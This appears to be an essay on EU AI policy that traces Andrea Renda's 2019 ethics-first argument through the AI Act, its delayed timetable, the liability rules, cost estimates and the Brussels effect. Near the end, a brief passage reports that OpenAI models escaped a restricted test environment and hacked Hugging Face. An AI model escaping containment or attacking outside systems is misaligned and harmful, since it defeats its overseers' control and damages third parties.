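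Renda also wanted victims to be able to claim compensation from a single company. If a self-driving car injures someone because a sensor fails, the car's operator would pay and could then recover the money from the sensor's maker. Otherwise the victim would have to find out which of several companies was at fault. He notes that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, even the authorities needed several days and Uber's help to trace what had happened.

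Renda thought existing EU law was largely adequate and mainly needed clarifying, including on whether the Product Liability Directive covered AI supplied as a service. The EU largely followed this approach in 2024, when it replaced the directive with a version that explicitly covers software, keeps liability strict and preserves a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

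In September 2022, the Commission proposed the other half of the EU's plan, an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

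The boundaries between risk levels would have been difficult to draw in any case. An earlier report by the Commission's expert group on liability had distinguished between high- and low-risk applications, and Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo argued that this distinction could create legal uncertainty.

The withdrawal of the proposed directive matters for the rejected applicant. The new product liability rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost chance of a job. The applicant can still sue under equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once there are facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are mostly in the software's logs, and the directive would have made them easier to get.

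### Models without a fixed use

Both the White Paper's test and the Act's list depend on knowing what a system is for. That was a sensible assumption when the White Paper was published in February 2020. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 four months later and ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act. A single model of this kind can rank CVs, write software and give medical advice, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for.

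Renda came close to anticipating part of this in the CEPS report, where he thought technology firms might supply most AI to small businesses as "pre-trained algorithms". He saw this as a reason against mandatory standards, because the suppliers would spare small firms the work of making AI ethical. Lawmakers later concluded nearly the opposite, that if many products depend on a few models, the companies that make the models need duties of their own.

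The Council and Parliament therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The EU regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. Every provider must document its model, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

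Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Ebers asks whether this chapter contradicts the risk-based approach. The chapter does depart from that approach, because computing power is at best a rough proxy for harm. But lawmakers could hardly have classified a model with thousands of uses by its use. A more worrying criticism comes from Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, who argues that "systemic risk" is so uncertain a category that private actors end up making key decisions about what it means. Some of this may be unavoidable, because the companies that make the models know most about them, but it gives those companies a say in how strict their own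 rules are.

An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants gives the system a high-risk purpose and can become its provider under the law, with a maker's duties. A small company could take on those duties without realizing it.

### The position in late 2026

In mid-2026, before most of the high-risk rules began to apply, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table follows the European Parliament's timetable, as updated in October 2026.

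| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
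| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The first eight prohibitions are in force, and the ninth is due to apply from 2 December 2026. Fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. But the core of the Act, which is also the part that owes most to the Ethics Guidelines, does not apply yet. For example, the rules for hiring software were due in August 2026 but will now apply 16 months later.

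Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The Act sets broad goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to work out the details. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Renda praised this method in 2019 as a flexible alternative to detailed legislation.

The standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others that month. By then, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. For these models, it points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

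Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus simplifies obligations for smaller organizations and adds the new prohibition, as described in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, from an EU research project. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only postponed them. That is a fair description for a company that must eventually comply, but the delay is a substantial change for someone applying for a job in 2027, because the maker of the software that ranks applicants has no duty under the Act to check it for bias until December of that year.

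## Europe's strategic position

Renda argues that the EU's focus on ethics also serves competitiveness, because it raises the standard companies must meet to sell in the Single Market. About 450 million people live in that market, so few large technology companies can ignore it. Strict rules could help European companies at home by stopping foreign rivals from undercutting them with products made with less care. They could also give European companies a head start abroad if other countries later adopted similar rules.

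Renda seems to have had the wider ambition in mind. A publisher's catalogue lists the chapter as "Europe's struggle to set global AI standards", probably a working title. The word "struggle" suggests he did not expect the task to be easy.

### How market access becomes influence

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that it depends on the size of the EU's market, not on coercion or diplomacy.

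Suppose an American company makes software for ranking job applicants and earns a profit of €600,000 a year in Europe. The effect would work like this:

1. The EU requires the company to check its training data for bias and to keep logs. This costs €200,000 a year.
2. The company compares the cost with the profit it would lose by leaving. It stays, because it still earns €400,000.
3. It considers selling a version without the European features elsewhere. That would save €50,000 a year, but maintaining two versions would cost €150,000, so it sells the European version everywhere.
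4. The company now has costs that its American competitors avoid. It has less reason to oppose a similar law at home and may even lobby for one.

Three conditions have to hold. The EU must be able to enforce its rules, or the company will risk breaking them to save the €200,000. The market must be too large to leave, which it would not be for a start-up that earns €100,000 there. And it must be expensive to make separate versions of the product for different regions.

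Mok's main example of success is the GDPR, which many multinational firms applied outside Europe and many governments imitated. AI rules are likely to have more mixed results. A company usually trains a model once for all its customers, so better training data would benefit applicants in Texas as well as in Spain. But the company can easily limit other duties to Europe, such as registering the software or telling applicants about it.

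Even if the Brussels effect works perfectly, it gives the EU influence but doesn't necessarily increase European companies' sales. A large American company could follow European rules everywhere and still outsell every European competitor. Ethics is a competitive strategy only if European companies also find the rules easier to meet than their rivals do, which is the weakest part of the argument.

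### Why Renda thought Europe should lead

The CEPS report covers the international situation more fully. China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, while the United States was taking what Renda called a "hands-off" approach. He expected many developed countries to treat AI as critical infrastructure within about ten years, because it would help to run energy grids, hospitals and the food supply. He thought governments would then fear foreign interference and be tempted, even in democracies, by "AI sovereignty", which means protecting data and computing systems as national assets.

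Renda considered a global agreement on even minimum standards for responsible AI unlikely because so much was at stake. He saw a "huge gap in leadership" that the United States and China probably did not want to fill. Only a united EU could fill it. If it did not, private standards bodies would shape the technical rules alone.

Renda's forecast about sovereignty has held up well, but the trend he predicted makes European leadership harder. A government that sees AI as critical infrastructure will want its own systems and rules. If its companies sell mainly to customers at home, the EU has little leverage over them through access to the Single Market.

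Renda was somewhat too pessimistic about international agreement. In May 2019, three months after the CEPS report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted principles for trustworthy AI, which G20 ministers later endorsed. The principles are voluntary, so his prediction still holds for binding standards.

Ulnicane cites the EU's role in developing the OECD principles as an example of the EU's normative power. A government can adopt such principles without selling anything in Europe. Market power, by contrast, only works on companies that need European customers, but it works even if they dislike the EU's values.

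The two kinds of power can also conflict. The Commission and member states wrote in their 2018 plan for AI that leading on ethics could become "a competitive advantage for European businesses". Ulnicane asks whether this makes ethics an instrument of business interests. If foreign governments think so, they may treat European rules as trade barriers and be harder to persuade.

Ulnicane also questions the emphasis on competition, citing the economist Paul Krugman's argument that countries do not compete the way businesses do. If EU rules lead an American company to sell fairer hiring software, European applicants benefit even if no European company does.

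### Is there a market for ethical AI?

Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (August 2019), he called the EU's hope of leading through ethics a "delusion" and gave three reasons.

Castro argued that few customers want to pay for ethics. In a survey by the center, only 19% of Americans said they would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design". This is a good objection to a voluntary label, but it doesn't apply to Renda's mechanism, because a company must meet a legal requirement whether or not its customers value it. Demand for toasters is also a poor guide to demand for hiring software, whose buyers can face discrimination claims.

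Renda also pointed out that Europe was not alone in caring about ethics, since the United States and China had published principles of their own. The EU later went beyond principles and passed a comprehensive binding law, while the United States still had no federal equivalent when Mok wrote in 2025.

Castro's best argument was that Europeans had no particular advantage in making AI ethical. At a leading 2018 conference on fairness and transparency in machine learning, 5% of the authors were European and 85% were American, even though it took place in Stockholm. One conference is a small sample, and writing papers is different from complying with a law, but the figures are some evidence against the assumption that European companies would find high standards easier to meet.

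### What the AI Act would cost

The Commission hired CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the cost of its planned law, and Renda led the project. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that each of the White Paper's five requirements would create and estimated how long each would take. They assumed an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop.

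| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Companies would do some of this work without a law and would get faster with practice, so the team expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower. That would reduce the total to roughly €18,700, or 11% of the development cost.

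In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher estimate for the whole economy in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also predicted that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center had started from the Commission's figures, which came largely from Renda's team.

| | Renda and colleagues | Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost by 2025 | €1.6–3.3 billion | €10.9 billion |
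| Who pays | The global AI industry | European businesses |
| Main assumption about scope | 10% of AI systems are high-risk | More than a third of the non-financial economy, by value, is in "high-risk" sectors |
| Cost to a small company | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year | Up to €400,000 for one high-risk product |

CEPS replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It said the center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems. CEPS also said the center had ignored the work that companies already did and had counted entire sectors as high-risk, whereas the proposal listed particular uses within them. In education, for example, software that grades students is high-risk, but most other software is not.

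CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right on all these points. On the first point, if only 10% of AI is high-risk, a rough calculation cuts Mueller's figure of €10.9 billion a year to about €1.1 billion, before any deduction for existing practice.

The lower estimate has weaknesses too. The 10% is an assumption, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%. Renda's team left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and it warned that too few organizations were qualified to certify AI products. It also finished before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models.

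CEPS was least reassuring about small companies. It replied that a company pays the full price of a quality management system only if it doesn't already have one, and that the cost per product falls as the company adds products. But a start-up with a single high-risk product may well have no such system, and it can't spread the cost as a large company with 20 products can. Setting one up could cost more than the €170,000 the start-up spent on development.

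How much of the cost of compliance is fixed matters more for Renda's argument than the total. If much of it is fixed, strict rules favor large companies, and most of the largest in AI are American. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson sensibly set aside the economy-wide totals and examined the costs to individual organizations.

The higher number, €31 billion, is still cited. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, uses it in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which calls for lighter rules on makers of machinery and medical devices. Criticism has also come from outside industry. Meyers (2024) notes in *Implementing the AI Act* that influential reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, had faulted the quality of recent EU regulation and its effect on growth.

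### From rules to capacity

Renda's emphasis moved towards investment. In *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind*, Balland and Renda (2023) looked at 822 of the world's leading AI start-ups and found that American companies had received about 61% of the funding, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. EU inventors accounted for 11% of recent AI patent applications, compared with 34% for the United States.

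Individual cities did better. Leading start-ups in Paris, for example, had raised about as much as those in Boston. But inventors in Europe's main centers worked mostly with partners in their own countries, so Balland and Renda called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built together. They wanted the EU to connect these centers and give small companies better access to data, skills and computing power.

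They wanted European AI partly for ethical reasons. Recommender systems from abroad had already determined much of what Europeans saw online, and they feared that language models would bring in foreign values in the same way. "Regulating is not enough", they wrote, because Europe also needed to create AI that the rest of the world would adopt.

In *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024), Renda proposed merging several existing ideas into one project. They included a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and a fund for public digital infrastructure. A week later, von der Leyen included a CERN for AI in her program for a second term, as the think tank ICFG reported. The idea had come up at a Commission seminar as early as 2017, so it can't be credited to Renda alone.

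In a 2025 interview for Funcas' *Europe's AI moment*, Renda described the AI Act as only half of what Europe needed. He said that the Act tries to build an "ecosystem of trust", but that Europe also needs an "ecosystem of excellence", which requires investment, infrastructure, data and skills. He argued that well-written regulation does not kill innovation. He also said that the United States supplied more than 80% of Europe's cloud services and about 95% of the AI models it used.

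Renda mostly extended his earlier view. The CEPS report had already discussed a CERN for AI and made recommendations on investment, so he never thought ethics alone would be enough. But he changed his mind, or at least his tone, on two subjects.

In 2019, Renda described sovereignty as a temptation that could divide the world. In 2025, he still called complete technological independence unachievable, but he wanted Europe to reduce its dependence where it was most exposed because he no longer took American friendship for granted.

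The other is the Brussels effect. Renda told Funcas that the Act would be difficult to replicate elsewhere and that many countries had been giving up on regulating AI. He called Donald Trump the "best hope" for the effect, because American deregulation was leading companies and investors to see Europe as more stable and trustworthy. Companies would then come to Europe because they liked its rules, whereas in the chapter they accept the rules because they need European customers.

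### The claim in 2026

Mok accepts that the European market is still large and attractive but thinks the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many other countries want language models trained on their own languages and cultures. He calls the effect "relatively passive" and proposes an active "Brussels Agenda", in which Europe would defend human rights and take a larger part in setting international standards.

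Events in 2026 mostly support Mok. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes press reports that the US government opposes international AI regulation and that Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. These efforts rely on diplomacy, which the Brussels effect was supposed to make unnecessary.

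The EU appears to have influenced how other governments classify AI, without persuading them to be as strict. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on AI for sensitive uses, including hiring. But it bans no uses outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a company has little reason to change its products worldwide for rules that nobody enforces. The rules for hiring software are still a year away. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarizes. The article calls the Act a former blueprint that has become a "cautionary tale". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also reports growing doubts about whether regulators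 have enough resources.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed a gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the EU could act. The EU's leverage through the Single Market depends on a company wanting to sell there, so it is weakest against dangers that arise earlier.

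The EU has begun to plan for the capacity that Renda asked for. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had similarly argued that Europe's credibility as a regulator depends on an ambitious industrial policy. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 put investment, infrastructure and skills first. The Dutch think tank HCSS called this a decisive shift from regulation towards growth. The EU also plans large AI computing centers, known as "gigafactories".

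Renda has been cautious about these plans. In a November 2025 report (announced in AISB's *Food for thought*, 2025), he and Nicoleta Kyosovska ask whether the centers will be sanctuaries of innovation or "cathedrals in the desert". He had already said that Europe lacked more than computing power. A start-up that rents time in a gigafactory will still need data, skilled staff and customers.
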